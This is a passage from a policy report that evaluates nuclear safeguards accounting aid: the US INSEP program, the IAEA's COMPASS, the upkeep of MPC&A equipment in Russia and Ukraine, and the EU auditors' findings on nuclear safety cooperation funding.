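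The specialists then comment on draft laws and regulations and on the authority's procedures, which might include one for the questionnaire in which a plant describes its design to the IAEA. After that they train the authority's staff to inspect plants and enforce the regulations, and operators to take a physical inventory and measure their material. INSEP also trains local instructors and arranges visits to laboratories and plants. A first reactor takes years to plan and build, and new duties arise along the way, so the advisers have good reason to keep returning.

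In 2014 NNSA counted more than 25 partners, over 100 current projects and more than 240 finished ones. It was training over 500 foreign specialists a year, or about 20 per partner. These figures come from the program itself and measure what it delivered. *Innovations in DOE/NNSA's International Nuclear Safeguards Engagement Program*, an abstract by Durbin, an NNSA official, for an IAEA symposium, calls INSEP "much more than a training program" and says its overall goal is more effective and efficient IAEA safeguards. That is a better aim than a number of trainees, but the abstract includes no measure of it.

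IAEA experts regularly attend INSEP events, which a busy agency would be unlikely to allow if it thought the events were useless. Their attendance is some outside evidence that the events are useful, but it doesn't show that any partner's reports improved.

NNSA's brochure also lists goals that could help decide when a partner no longer needs advice, including adequate laws, enough staff and money, and correct, complete and timely declarations. But the brochure doesn't set a level at which INSEP would stop. A level would be fairly easy to set for declarations. For example, NNSA and the partner could agree to end advice on reporting after three years in which the IAEA received every report on time and found no major errors.

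### The American budget

INSEP has no separate line in the US budget. Its money comes from the budget for international safeguards, which also pays for other work, such as developing instruments, helping the IAEA monitor Iran, and building a uranium enrichment platform for training and tests. The table combines figures from the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) and *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Each US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year.

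| Millions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International safeguards, including INSEP | 76.2 | 94.2 | 83.6 (requested) | Not shown |
| Safeguards, nuclear verification and civil nuclear cooperation | 168.1 | 185.3 | 163.4 | 165.3 |
| Whole nonproliferation and arms control office | 212.4 | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 |

The department stopped showing the safeguards figure separately when it regrouped the office's budget for 2027. For 2025, the new line for supply chains equals the old line for export controls to the thousand dollars, so the other two new lines must contain safeguards, verification and civil nuclear cooperation. Congress gave those three activities 12% less in 2026 than in 2025, and slightly less than in 2024.

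It is unclear how much of the cut reached INSEP. In its 2026 request, the department attributed the office's savings to the enrichment platform, which was nearly complete, and to lower spending on international engagements, training and verification exercises. Finishing the platform does not affect INSEP's partners, but spending less on engagements and training could, because that is the help they receive. The department also wanted partner countries to bear more of the cost. Congress then approved $9 million less for the office than the department had requested, so the administration was responsible for only part of the reduction.

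The effect on staff is harder to trace. In hearings on the 2027 budget, some members of Congress discussed proposed cuts to NNSA's nonproliferation budget and staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*. The office that includes INSEP would receive about as much as in 2026, but the budget tables don't show how many people advise partner countries. Losing even one adviser can set a partnership back, because a successor has to learn the country's rules and get to know its officials.

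### How COMPASS works

The IAEA launched COMPASS in September 2020. It already offered courses, legal advice and expert reviews on request, and COMPASS combined them into a single plan for each country. The IAEA's *Progress brief Year 1 of the 2024–2026 cycle* describes the steps:

1. An ISSAS team examines the country's accounting system.
2. The IAEA and the country's officials turn the team's recommendations into a work plan with dates and performance indicators.
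3. The IAEA pairs the country with up to three partner states that have suitable experience.
4. The IAEA and the partners provide training, legal advice, software or equipment.
5. Every quarter, IAEA staff compare progress with the plan and its indicators.

An IAEA officer leads the work with each country and brings in other staff, including lawyers and people from the inspection divisions. Someone who has inspected plants can tell an authority which mistakes cause the most trouble.

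The quarterly review should reveal a delay early enough to deal with it. But the review is internal, and its summary goes to one of the IAEA's own directors. The brief also doesn't list the indicators, which matters because the IAEA can meet an indicator that counts courses held without any change at the authority, while one that counts reports received on time requires the authority to improve.

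### The pilot in seven states

The pilot covered Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan. It was due to end in December 2022 but ran until March 2023. The IAEA conducted 96 activities, about 14 per country, according to its short account of the pilot, *COMPASS*.

The IAEA's *Guiding Countries in Strengthening their State Systems of Accounting*, written in September 2022, reports that six of the seven states had received training on the legal basis of safeguards and help in reviewing their laws and regulations. Türkiye, which was building its first nuclear power plant, needed training for both the plant's staff and the regulator. The Czech nuclear regulator had given four webinars, hosted three technical visits and sent an expert to one of the pilot states. In November 2022, participants also visited Zwentendorf, an Austrian nuclear power plant that never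 operated and now serves partly as a training site, the IAEA reported a year later. Because the plant never ran, trainees can see equipment there that radiation would make inaccessible elsewhere.

The IAEA credits the pilot with the adoption of "new laws, regulations and/or procedures" across the seven states, but doesn't name them in its account of the pilot or say which country adopted what. The wording would also cover a country that changed only an office procedure, which is much easier than passing a law.

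Malaysia gave the most specific account. An official at its Department of Atomic Energy said that in two years COMPASS had helped it review its safeguards regulations, develop technical guidelines and license conditions, and improve training at the authority. License conditions are practical for a regulator that can't wait for a new law, because it can add a reporting duty to a plant's existing license. These comments appeared on the IAEA's own website, so the list of documents COMPASS helped with is better evidence than the description of the program as a "game changer."

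Malaysia also offers a rare chance to follow one country through both programs. By 2014 NNSA listed it, along with Jordan, among the countries that had received sustained help from INSEP, mainly with carrying out the additional protocol. Several years later, the Malaysian official said that COMPASS had helped identify gaps in the country's safeguards work, so American advice had evidently left some gaps. Perhaps INSEP had concentrated on the protocol while COMPASS looked at the whole accounting system, or trained staff had left, or Malaysia's needs had changed. The published accounts don't show which explanation is right, or whether the authority's reports to the IAEA improved under either program.

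Two countries later helped pay for this kind of aid. The United Arab Emirates was on the same 2014 list of INSEP partners and is now one of nine states that have given money to COMPASS. Saudi Arabia received aid in the COMPASS pilot and then helped fund the next cycle. The IAEA's August 2025 report leaves Saudi Arabia out of its list of partners, but the first-year brief and the program's main web page, the IAEA's *COMPASS*, include it.

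A government that pays for a program after taking part in it probably thought the help was worth having. Praise is less convincing because it costs nothing. But both countries are rich and have diplomatic reasons to support the IAEA. Their contributions are little evidence of the state of their own accounts, and Rwanda or Guatemala could have benefited just as much without being able to pay.

### The 2024–2026 cycle

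In December 2023 the IAEA chose Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana for the first regular cycle, which began the next month. It reported 16 activities in the first year. Half were opening events and meetings with the four governments. The other eight were all for Bangladesh or Ghana:

| Country | Activities in 2024, apart from opening events and meetings |
|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Joint review of regulations; accounting course for the regulator; mock inspection at the Rooppur nuclear power plant; webinar on management systems; meeting on accounting procedures |
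| Ghana | Two online sessions on writing procedures; briefing on the review of its nuclear law and regulations |

Reviewers had already examined Bangladesh's system in 2022, so the IAEA could begin helping Bangladesh while it was still finding out what the other countries needed. It completed its review of Cameroon, which included a visit to a small site in Douala, in July 2024. Cameroon was also reorganizing its regulator that year. Bolivia's review did not take place until March 2025, 14 months into the cycle, which left about 20 months for the work that was supposed to follow.

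The IAEA is right to find out what is wrong before it sends experts, but when a program has a fixed length, a late diagnosis leaves less time for help. The IAEA could avoid this by reviewing each country before its three years begin, as it in effect did with Bangladesh. Applicants would wait longer to join but would have a work plan from the first month.

The mock inspection at Rooppur was well timed because Bangladesh was preparing to run its first power reactors. A mock inspection lets the authority and the plant rehearse the steps of a real one, such as comparing the ledger with the fuel in storage. It is more likely than a seminar to reveal problems such as incomplete records or confusion about who may open a storage area and who keeps the key, and the authority and the plant can fix these before an IAEA inspector arrives.

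Ghana's legal review continued in February 2025 with a four-day workshop in Vienna. The Embassy of Ghana reports that officials from the Nuclear Regulatory Authority and the Attorney General's Department attended with IAEA staff. Including the government's lawyers was sensible because they can object to a draft during the workshop instead of after the regulator has finished it.

In the year to June 2025, the IAEA delivered 20 activities, including two joint reviews of regulations, two national training courses and a mock inspection. The 2024 count includes some of the same activities, so the totals can't be added. The IAEA's reports for this period describe reviews of regulations in the new cycle but don't name any law or regulation that any of the four countries adopted afterwards.

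In November 2026 Massimo Aparo, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, cited the completion of the cycle as an example of recent progress, Xinhua reported from the agency's safeguards symposium. The IAEA had promised a final report and a long-term evaluation of the effect on each country's accounting system, but it does not appear to have published either. A final report could answer the most basic questions by listing, for each country, which activities were planned, which were delivered, and which rules came into force.

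### Staying or moving on

INSEP's main advantage is continuity. An authority that loses 20% of its trained officials a year will have lost about half of those who attended the opening event by the end of a three-year cycle. COMPASS may finish its work plan just as new people take over the procedures it helped write. An INSEP adviser can return in the fifth year and explain to them why a rule exists. With the right tools, advisers can also help between visits. *Learning Management System User Requirements* (2021), a study for INSEP by Brookhaven National Laboratory and others, concluded that existing NNSA training portals could meet the program's needs for online teaching. Using them would make it cheaper to stay in touch with a country, though the study compared software and did not test whether officials learned from it.

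In a long partnership, an authority that can always call an American laboratory may never learn to do its hardest tasks alone. Because COMPASS has a fixed term, both sides have to decide what the authority must be able to do by the end, and they record this in the work plan. INSEP could get much of the same benefit by agreeing on a written list of such goals with each partner every few years.

Neither program's cost per country is public. If INSEP had received all $94.2 million in safeguards money in 2025 and had 40 partners, it would have spent about $2.4 million on each. The true figure must be much lower, because the same money paid for instruments, the enrichment platform and other work. For COMPASS, the IAEA's first-year brief lists the donors but not the amounts. Even a total would leave out much of the help, since partner states often contribute their experts' time instead of money.

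COMPASS has reached far fewer countries, 11 since 2020. In 2019, about 20 states had nuclear facilities but barely checked operators' figures. Helping that many would take COMPASS 15 years at a rate of four countries every three years, so it can't replace bilateral programs at its present size.

The two programs also differ in how closely they follow a donor's interests. INSEP consults the IAEA about what partners need, but the US government decides where to spend the money. For 2027 the Department of Energy describes much of its safeguards work as support for American nuclear exports. About half of the 2025 safeguards money seems to fall under civil nuclear cooperation in the new budget categories, if all the verification money went to the other category. The department also wants the United States to be other countries' preferred nuclear partner, and is supporting negotiations on 20 new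 cooperation agreements.

This can work well for a country that plans to buy an American reactor, because the country needs a good accounting system and the United States has a reason to help it build one early. A country with a few kilograms of uranium and no plans to buy anything has less to offer the United States. Any state with a safeguards agreement can apply to COMPASS, whose partners include the United States and Russia. An authority can therefore get advice without choosing between rival suppliers, although it still depends on the IAEA to select it and on partners to volunteer.

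Both programs are vulnerable to sudden cuts. INSEP depends on funding that the US Congress approves each year. COMPASS has been part of the IAEA's regular set of services since 2024, but it still runs mainly on extrabudgetary funding, which no member state has to provide. Having nine funders spreads the risk only if none of them provides most of the money, and the IAEA hasn't said how much each one gives. The United States is one of the nine, so it could cut its funding for both programs at once, which could also affect a country that relies on COMPASS because INSEP has left.

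The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists strengthening national authorities and measuring their progress among the 17 capabilities that most need outside support. The agency plans to ask some donors for sustained funding in particular areas, such as training, to make its income more predictable. It could also admit only as many countries as it can pay for until the end of the cycle. Fewer countries would get in when money was short, but those that did could count on an adviser returning after they had tried the new procedures.

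## Handing over equipment and ending the aid

After the donor leaves, someone still has to pay to calibrate scales, update software and replace worn parts. A plant that can't afford this may soon be sending bad figures again. Sweden therefore included three years of maintenance with each system. The United States faced a much larger version of this problem in Russia, where it left the best public record of a handover.

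The Department of Energy set up the Material Protection, Control, and Accounting (MPC&A) program in 1995, and NNSA later ran it. Over two decades the United States spent more than $1 billion to improve security at Russian nuclear sites. The program paid for both guarding and counting nuclear material, and most of the published evidence covers the two together. The evidence therefore shows more about what happens to donated equipment than about the quality of Russia's accounts. Much of this evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress.

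### What the United States installed

The Soviet Union had protected its nuclear material mainly by watching the people who worked with it and punishing offenders severely. That system weakened in the 1990s, just as late wages gave some workers a reason to steal. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001), about 603 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium were at risk. As little as 25 kg of the uranium, or less of the plutonium, could be enough for a bomb.

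American specialists usually began with quick improvements. They had windows bricked up, fitted stronger doors and locks, put seals on containers, and required two people to be present whenever anyone handled the material. Later they added motion detectors, cameras, alarm stations and computerized accounting systems.

At Mayak, a large plutonium producer, the program laid one-ton interlocking concrete blocks over trenches that held more than 5,000 containers of plutonium. Each container had a bar code and a tamper-resistant seal, so staff could check it against the records without opening it. At an institute in Obninsk, the project team worked out a faster way to take inventory and encouraged staff to seal containers they seldom used. The program also supported a national database of nuclear material, but by early 2001 only 20% of the sites with weapons-usable material were reporting to it.

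By then the program had installed complete or partial systems in 115 of the 252 buildings that needed them. Those 115 buildings held about 32% of the material at risk.

### Installed but not always used

GAO staff visited nine Russian sites for the 2001 report and found that the new systems were reducing the risk of theft. But they saw problems at three. One left the gate to its central storage facility open and unattended during the day so employees would not have to use the combination locks. At another, guards did not react when the visitors set off the metal detectors, and the nuclear material monitors were not working. The third had received heavy containers that could be bolted to the floor, but some stood empty while the material stayed in older, weaker ones.

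A donor that counted deliveries would have recorded all three sites as successes. The Department of Energy had no systematic way to find such problems. Its review panel read project documents and met the American teams, but generally did not go to Russia. In 1997 the department had asked Lawrence Livermore, a US national laboratory, for a way to measure whether the systems worked. The department rejected the laboratory's 30-element method as too complex and slow, but a much shorter checklist would have been enough to catch an open gate.

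The department also didn't know what the systems would cost to run. It had based its forecast on generic assumptions instead of an estimate for each site, and it had not compared running costs with what the sites could afford. It had planned to support each site for up to three years after installation, but found that some would need longer. At six of the nine sites, Russian officials told GAO that they would have difficulty operating the systems without aid.

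In 1995 the department expected to finish the work by 2002 for $400 million. By 2001 it expected to spend about $2.2 billion more in Russia, with aid continuing until 2020. That included $823.1 million to finish installing security systems and almost as much, $711.8 million, for long-term operation and maintenance, including help for Russian regulators. The number of buildings had tripled, and the collapse of the Russian economy in 1998 had ended hopes that Russia could soon take over the costs.

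The aid may also have discouraged some sites from giving up material they no longer needed. Officials at a plant that converted highly enriched uranium into a safer form told GAO they had trouble getting uranium to convert. Other sites believed they would get more American money by keeping theirs. Each building that holds such material needs guards, inventories and maintenance, so a donor could save money by offering sites some other benefit for emptying a building.

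GAO recommended a system for long-term monitoring of the equipment and an estimate of how much support the sites would need. It later closed both as implemented. The department had begun joint visits with Russian officials, expanded performance testing, and written a strategic plan with cost estimates and an exit strategy. But the visits could continue only as long as Russia allowed them.

### Paying for upkeep

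GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) found that the share of the program's spending that went to work on buildings with nuclear material fell from 72% in 1993–2000 to 43% in 2001–2002. More of the money went to other work, including maintaining installed equipment, protecting material in transit, and writing regulations.

GAO called this work essential to the program's long-term success but worried that it was drawing the program away from its main goal. The criticism is only partly fair, because a detector is useless once it breaks. But the department had moved money to upkeep because it was running short of buildings to work on, not because a study had shown the need. Russia was refusing access to 98 of the 133 buildings in its nuclear weapons complex, and the department had already spent about $1 million on security at one building its staff had never been allowed to enter.

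A separate Defense Department program for nuclear warheads shows what can happen when the recipient agrees to pay part of the cost. In late 1997 the United States began delivering 123 km of security fencing, which the Russian defense ministry had agreed to install at its own expense. By spring 2002 the ministry reported that it had put up 42 km, about a third of the total. It lacked the money for experienced contractors, who would have charged about $1 million per kilometer, or roughly $120 million for all of it. The Defense Department would not pay for the installation because Russia would not let the department's staff see the sites.

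### Seven elements of sustainability

In 2007 GAO again reported progress at Russian sites but called Russia's ability to sustain the improvements uncertain. Congress had set a deadline of January 2013 for Russia to be ready to take over, and later moved it to January 2018. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) describes how NNSA judged each site's readiness on seven elements, each with several indicators. The table gives one indicator per element and applies it to an imaginary plant that has just received a new scale.

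| Element | One of the indicators | What it could mean for the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Site organization | The site has documented clear roles and responsibilities | A named person is in charge of the scale |
| Documentation | The site has written procedures for all key activities | Staff have instructions for weighing and recording a container |
| Training | The site has set up and funded its own training | New employees can learn to use the scale at the plant |
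| Operational cost analysis | The site has identified life-cycle and replacement costs | The manager knows what calibration costs and when the scale will need replacing |
| Maintenance, repair and calibration | The site has spare parts, and warranties or service contracts | A repair firm has agreed to come when the scale breaks |
| Performance testing | The site finds and corrects deficiencies | Staff regularly weigh a known standard and correct any error |
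| Configuration management | Suitable staff review changes to the system | Nobody moves the scale or alters its software without approval |

American project teams rated each element at 25 sites as low, medium, high or unknown. In 2010 GAO found limited progress. By the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings had risen by about half and the number of low ratings had fallen by about half. Site organization received the most high ratings and had improved the most. Many sites still had low ratings.

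The public version of the report doesn't give the number of ratings at each level or the scores of individual sites. The 25 sites had 175 ratings in total, and GAO's description would fit a rise from 20 high ratings to 30 or from 60 to 90. The raters also worked for the program, so they had some interest in seeing progress.

They still reported many problems. The six most common concerns in their final reports were money for upkeep, testing whether the systems worked, the response of guard forces, physical protection, attitudes to security, and access to the sites. Organization probably scored best because a site can appoint a manager and write a plan without finding money for a new detector every few years.

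### The end of cooperation

In December 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Russia's actions in Ukraine, Russia ended nearly all the cooperation, three years before the aid was due to end. This left some work unfinished. One site never got a $300,000 software update for its central alarm station and other security systems because Russia had not yet signed the agreement for it. At another, workers had not finished installing several kilometers of fencing, guard towers and sensors. The site planned to complete the job, but the Americans could not check whether it did.

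NNSA could not give GAO a complete list of the projects it had finished at the 25 sites. Some records lacked detail, and NNSA had folded several projects into other programs without closing them out.

By 2020 few Americans had visited the sites since the break, and NNSA's information was mostly from 2014 or earlier. Some equipment supplied in the early years, such as cameras, was already outdated when cooperation ended. The people GAO interviewed disagreed about whether Russia was spending enough to make up for the lost American money. One expert said that sites with their own income, for example from selling medical isotopes, were better able to pay.

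Regulation was a partial exception. NNSA continued some work with Russia's civilian nuclear regulator after 2014, and that project provided technical support for 11 regulations. Outsiders didn't know whether the sites obeyed them, and fines for breaking them were thought to be negligible.

Experts outside government thought that Russian sites were probably well protected against intruders but not against theft by their own employees. Accounting matters for this kind of theft because an employee with a pass can walk through a gate, and a good inventory may be the only way to discover the loss. But GAO interviewed only six such experts, and Russia refused to let it speak to officials or site staff. The report is good evidence of how the aid ended, but it can't show how much of the equipment still worked in 2020.

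### Ukraine

The United States had another chance to plan a handover in Ukraine. After Russia's invasion in 2022, Congress gave NNSA an extra $161.3 million for its response. GAO's *Ukraine* (2025) describes work that NNSA paid for, including radiation detectors, security at nuclear and radiological sites, emergency training and backup generators. Little of this work concerned nuclear material accounting, but the problems of transferring responsibility are much the same.

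NNSA had already handed over some work, including managing data from radiation sensors. In November 2024 it trained 12 Ukrainians, including some who would train others, and provided 30 three-year user licenses. If the licenses also began around then, they will expire in late 2027, and someone will have to pay for new ones. NNSA expected to transfer its border detectors in 2028. It planned to hand over responsibility for securing radioactive sources and maintaining the sensors once the war ended or the situation stabilized.

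NNSA offices were already testing whether their Ukrainian partners were ready to take over. The office that fights nuclear smuggling asks five yes-or-no questions every quarter, including whether the partner maintains its equipment and whether anyone evaluates the system. The office for radioactive sources has 47 questions about the country and 38 about each site. One is whether the site is paying costs that the American program used to cover, which is an especially good question because a site can't satisfy it just by writing a document.

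In June 2025 GAO criticized NNSA for having no formal transition plans and for not recording how the test results would affect its planning. NNSA officials replied that nobody knew how long the war would last or what Ukraine would be able to afford. Under martial law, they were also working with different agencies from those that would be responsible in peacetime. These difficulties are also reasons to write down who will inherit the equipment. GAO pointed out that NNSA could revise the plans as conditions changed.

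The Department of Energy agreed with GAO's recommendation, and NNSA completed plans for its two relevant programs in September 2025. The plans give costs and dates for each project, Ukraine's responsibilities, the requirements for keeping the work going, and how NNSA will check that Ukraine meets those requirements. GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented. A separate recommendation, on assessing fraud risk when a program changes, remains open.

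That is more than NNSA could show for many of its Russian projects, but it doesn't yet show that a Ukrainian agency will pay for repairs once American funding ends. The border detectors will be an early test of that.

### A procedure for handing over equipment

The American experience suggests that a donor should settle most of the handover before it buys anything. The first task is to estimate the running costs. Suppose a donor wants to give a safeguards authority an instrument that costs $200,000 and lasts ten years. With invented but plausible figures, the yearly cost might be:

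- $12,000 for calibration and repair
- $6,000 for spare parts
- $4,000 for software
- $3,000 for training new users
- $20,000 set aside for a replacement

The total is $45,000 a year, or 22.5% of the purchase price. Even without the replacement fund, the authority would spend $250,000 over ten years on an instrument that cost $200,000. If it can afford only $15,000 a year and costs stay proportional to price, it should get an instrument priced at about $67,000, because a cheaper instrument that still works in year eight is usually worth more than a better one that stopped in year three.

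The recipient state should then put the cost in its budget, under the name of the body that will pay. The finance ministry should agree to this, because a safeguards office can't commit money it doesn't control. The Russian defense ministry's promise to install the fencing shows that unfunded commitments are unreliable.

Spare parts should arrive with the equipment, because customs can hold up later shipments and a plant can't wait months for a fuse. The donor should also sign a repair contract with a firm in or near the country before choosing which equipment to buy. Project teams in Russia came to prefer Russian-made equipment because sites could service it more easily. Most small states don't make such instruments, but a firm that already services laboratory or hospital equipment may be able to learn the simpler repairs.

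Donor and recipient should share the running costs for several years. The Department of Energy planned to reduce its support for most Russian sites gradually. For the invented instrument, a five-year schedule could look like this:

| Year | Donor pays | Recipient pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | $33,750 | $11,250 |
| 3 | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| 4 | $11,250 | $33,750 |
| 5 | Nothing | $45,000 |

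The donor would pay $112,500 on top of the purchase price. In return, it would learn in the second year whether the recipient pays its share, while that share is small and there is still time to find out why if it doesn't. If the donor instead paid everything for three years, it would learn this only after leaving.

The agreement should also give the donor the right to check the equipment later, perhaps one year and three years after its last payment. On a short visit, someone can watch the staff use the instrument, look at the calibration record and ask who paid for the last repair. A program that stays in contact with a country, as INSEP does, could add this check to a trip it had already planned.

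The agreement should specify what happens if a visit is impossible. In 2000 the Department of Energy began to allow substitutes at sensitive Russian buildings, such as photographs, videotapes, a visit by a single team member, or a signed statement from the site's director. It would pay only after it had received the agreed evidence. In wartime Ukraine, NNSA and its contractors asked for photos or videos showing that equipment had arrived and worked. Pictures are weaker evidence than a visit because the person taking them can leave out problems, such as an open gate, but they are much better than no evidence.

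Finally, both sides should sign a list of everything delivered, with serial numbers, and the donor should hand over manuals, passwords and supplier contacts on the day of installation. Donors who leave this for the final year may run out of time, because aid can end earlier than expected, as it did in Russia.

### How far Russia is a guide

Russia had hundreds of tonnes of weapons-usable material, much of it in secret cities, and a long rivalry with the country offering help. Few other recipients of accounting aid are like this. A state with one research reactor might need only a few instruments, all of which visitors could see in a day. It would probably have fewer secrets to protect and less reason to refuse a follow-up visit.

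Russia also differs from countries without nuclear weapons in how it is inspected. The NPT does not require Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, to place its material under IAEA safeguards, so outsiders could learn far less about the sites once American visits ended. In a country without nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors keep coming after the donor leaves, and they will notice if a plant's measurements get worse. They can't pass confidential findings to the donor, but the recipient can agree to share what the IAEA tells it.

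In other respects, small states are worse off than Russia, which had its own nuclear industry, security equipment manufacturers, and thousands of specialists. If Russian sites still needed help with warranties and spare parts, a regulator with a handful of staff will probably need it too, though for far less equipment. Such a regulator is also less able to improvise repairs.

Aid can end suddenly in other countries too, if a donor's parliament cuts the budget or a coup makes cooperation impossible. In Russia, the early end did less damage at sites that already had the equipment, the procedures and their own income. Donors can limit the damage by finishing the work at one plant, including the repair contract and the training, before they start at the next.

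## Judging whether the aid worked

A donor that gives a plant a new scale can count the scale on the day it arrives. It takes a year or more to learn whether the plant's figures have improved, and nobody may ever know whether the scale reduced the risk of uranium theft. Evaluators call the scale an output, the better figures an outcome, and the lower risk, which is the reason for the aid, an impact.

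For accounting aid, the chain might look like this:

1. The donor delivers a scale and trains two people to use it.
2. The plant's staff use the scale and keep it accurate.
3. The authority sends the IAEA correct reports on time.
4. The accounts would reveal a theft sooner, so fewer people attempt one.

Any step can fail even if the one before it succeeded. *International nuclear safety cooperation* (European Court of Auditors, 2026) describes an example at Chornobyl in Ukraine. A dry store for spent reactor fuel, partly funded by the EU, was finished in 2021 to replace an old pool that could leak. The operator planned to move 2,500 fuel assemblies a year, but from 2022 to 2024, during the war, it moved fewer than 630 a year. In June 2025 about 80% of the fuel was still in the pool, so the aid had produced its intended output but not yet most of the benefit.

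Programs have understandable reasons to report outputs, such as the number of courses they gave, even though a parliament that sees only that number can't tell whether to pay for more courses. A program controls how many courses it gives, knows the number by the end of the budget year, and can publish it without anyone's permission. An outcome such as better reports to the IAEA may come only after the program has asked for its next budget, and the figures belong to another government. A war or an election can also prevent an outcome the program promised.

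### What the EU auditors found

The 2026 audit covers the EU's Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation, which has about €300 million for 2021–2027. The fund pays for work on reactor safety, radioactive waste and contaminated sites, and one of its three objectives is effective safeguards in countries outside the EU. Accounting aid therefore comes under the same rules and monitoring as the fund's other work.

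Between 2014 and 2024 the fund financed 173 contracts in 20 countries and seven multinational regions. The auditors examined 14 of these contracts, in Armenia, Central Asia, Iran and Ukraine. They read the documents for all 14, interviewed officials and recipients, and visited Armenia and Uzbekistan. They held video calls instead of a planned visit to Ukraine.

| What the auditors checked | Result |
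|---|---|
| The contract delivered its outputs on the original schedule | 2 of 14 |
| It delivered everything planned, among those with the work finished or the contract closed | 5 of 7 |
| It had a table of objectives and indicators | 9 of 14 |
| Those indicators went beyond outputs | 2 of 14 |
| The Commission had hired outsiders to review the results | 5 of 14 |
| It required recipients to keep using and maintaining what they received | None |

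Delays ran from 11 to 48 months. The auditors chose contracts mainly for their size, and six of the 14 were for construction or clean-up, which often runs late. So the share of late contracts among all 173 could well be lower. The findings on monitoring probably apply more widely, because they reflect how the Commission writes and follows up its contracts.

One contract expired in 2022 without achieving any of its main aims. It was supposed to set up a system to monitor water near old uranium mines in Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan and warn of contamination crossing a border. The project never secured the agreements it needed with the three countries, and the pandemic made things worse. Clean-up of the mines went ahead without the warning system.

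In Armenia, the EU has supported the nuclear regulator and the country's only nuclear power plant since the 1990s. Both still lack staff or expertise, and at the end of 2024 five EU projects worth about €12 million were under way there. The aid may have failed to build lasting skills, or a small country with a 45-year-old reactor may always need some outside experts. The contracts give little evidence either way, because most of those that supplied experts didn't define in advance exactly what the experts should produce.

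The missing maintenance requirement would be easy to add. A contract could require the recipient to use an instrument for five years and answer a short questionnaire about it each year. The one supply contract the auditors examined included a first set of spare parts and help with installation. The Commission has agreed to collect information on whether recipients use what they were given, and to visit where necessary. The auditors set the end of 2028 as the target date for this. GAO found empty American-supplied containers in Russia on such visits.

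The European Court of Auditors also reported improvements, such as less radioactivity at cleaned-up sites and a lower risk of a release from the Armenian plant. It took these results from implementation reports, so they are weaker evidence than independent measurements would be.

Results can also disappear. The arch over Chornobyl's destroyed reactor, part of a €2.2 billion plan, worked from 2019 until a drone damaged it in February 2025. It is no longer fit for purpose and needs major repairs. An evaluator who called it a success in 2020 would have to report a serious problem now, although the builders' work is the same. Evaluators should therefore date each result and say what could undo it.

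### The Iranian contracts

The audit mentions safeguards as an aim only for the sampled work in Iran. The EU offered Iran help with nuclear safety and safeguards under the 2015 nuclear deal. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to break its commitments the next year. The Commission still launched new contracts in December 2021 and November 2023, worth €11.6 million in total.

The Commission signed one of these contracts 16 months after deciding to fund it and the other after 53 months. Travel restrictions on EU and Iranian officials then slowed the work, and sanctions made it hard to deliver equipment. The Commission knew about these obstacles when it signed. The auditors concluded that it had chosen the Iranian projects mainly for geopolitical reasons, and that the safety risk alone did not justify preferring them to proposals from the EU's neighborhood.

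The choice was a poor way to improve material accounts, because the IAEA was already warning about its ability to give assurance that Iran's program was peaceful. The audit doesn't show how much of the money was for safeguards or whether Iran's accounting improved.

In their *Replies of the European Commission and of the European External Action Service* (2026), the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service defended their support for the nuclear deal on the grounds that it had ensured "continued constructive dialogue and cooperation" on nuclear safety. That is a diplomatic aim, and indicators of better accounting would be little help in judging whether the EU achieved it.

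### What the Commission plans to change

EU auditors and the Commission have argued about nuclear safety aid since the 1990s. According to CORDIS's *Commission and Court of Auditors differ over nuclear safety*, the auditors also criticized the 1990–1997 programs, and the Commission responded by stressing what the programs had achieved.

This time the Commission agreed to add outcome indicators to its grants, but said that setting and measuring them for nuclear safety was "inherently difficult." It accepted only part of the recommendation to write a new strategy, and aims to finish the strategy by the end of 2029, a year later than the auditors wanted. It will offer contractors incentives to deliver on time only "whenever relevant and possible."

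The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2025) sets out what would replace the fund in 2028–2034. Of the proposed €966 million budget, €616 million would go to dismantling the EU's own research facilities and €350 million to work abroad. The amount for work abroad is about €50 million a year, compared with €43 million now, before allowing for inflation.

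The Commission acknowledges in the proposal that its results framework stayed "mainly output-oriented" despite repeated attempts to change it. It also lists poor data on outcomes as a risk. One new article could help by requiring a partner country to accept an evaluation of the work, and continued payment would depend on it.

Other parts are less promising. To receive safeguards aid, a country would have to belong to the NPT and have either concluded a comprehensive safeguards agreement or brought an additional protocol into force, so a state that sent every report late would still qualify. The indicators would come from a general regulation on the performance of EU programs, which is meant to reduce the number of indicators. A short list for the whole EU budget is unlikely to include whether nuclear accounting reports arrive on time, so the fund would need some measures of its own.

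In June 2026, EU governments agreed on parts of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation* (2026). They kept the safeguards objective and gave priority to strengthening regulators, but had not settled the budget. They also want international peer reviews to guide spending. Damiani's *Sophie Wilmès MEP proposes strengthening promotion of international conventions in nuclear field* reports a similar proposal from the European Parliament's lead member on the file, who also wants the Commission to give Parliament more information. But Parliament can only offer an opinion on this law, according to its *Instrument for Nuclear Safety Cooperation and Decommissioning* (2025).

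The peer reviews in the governments' text cover nuclear safety and radioactive waste. If the text also included the IAEA's reviews of accounting systems, the EU would have an outside description of a country's weaknesses before paying to correct them. A second review a few years later could then show whether those weaknesses remained.

### Inspectors already check the records

The Commission is right that reactor safety outcomes are hard to measure, because serious accidents are so rare that a badly run plant may operate for decades without one. Accounting produces results much more often, because plants regularly take inventory and file reports, and the IAEA checks their figures.

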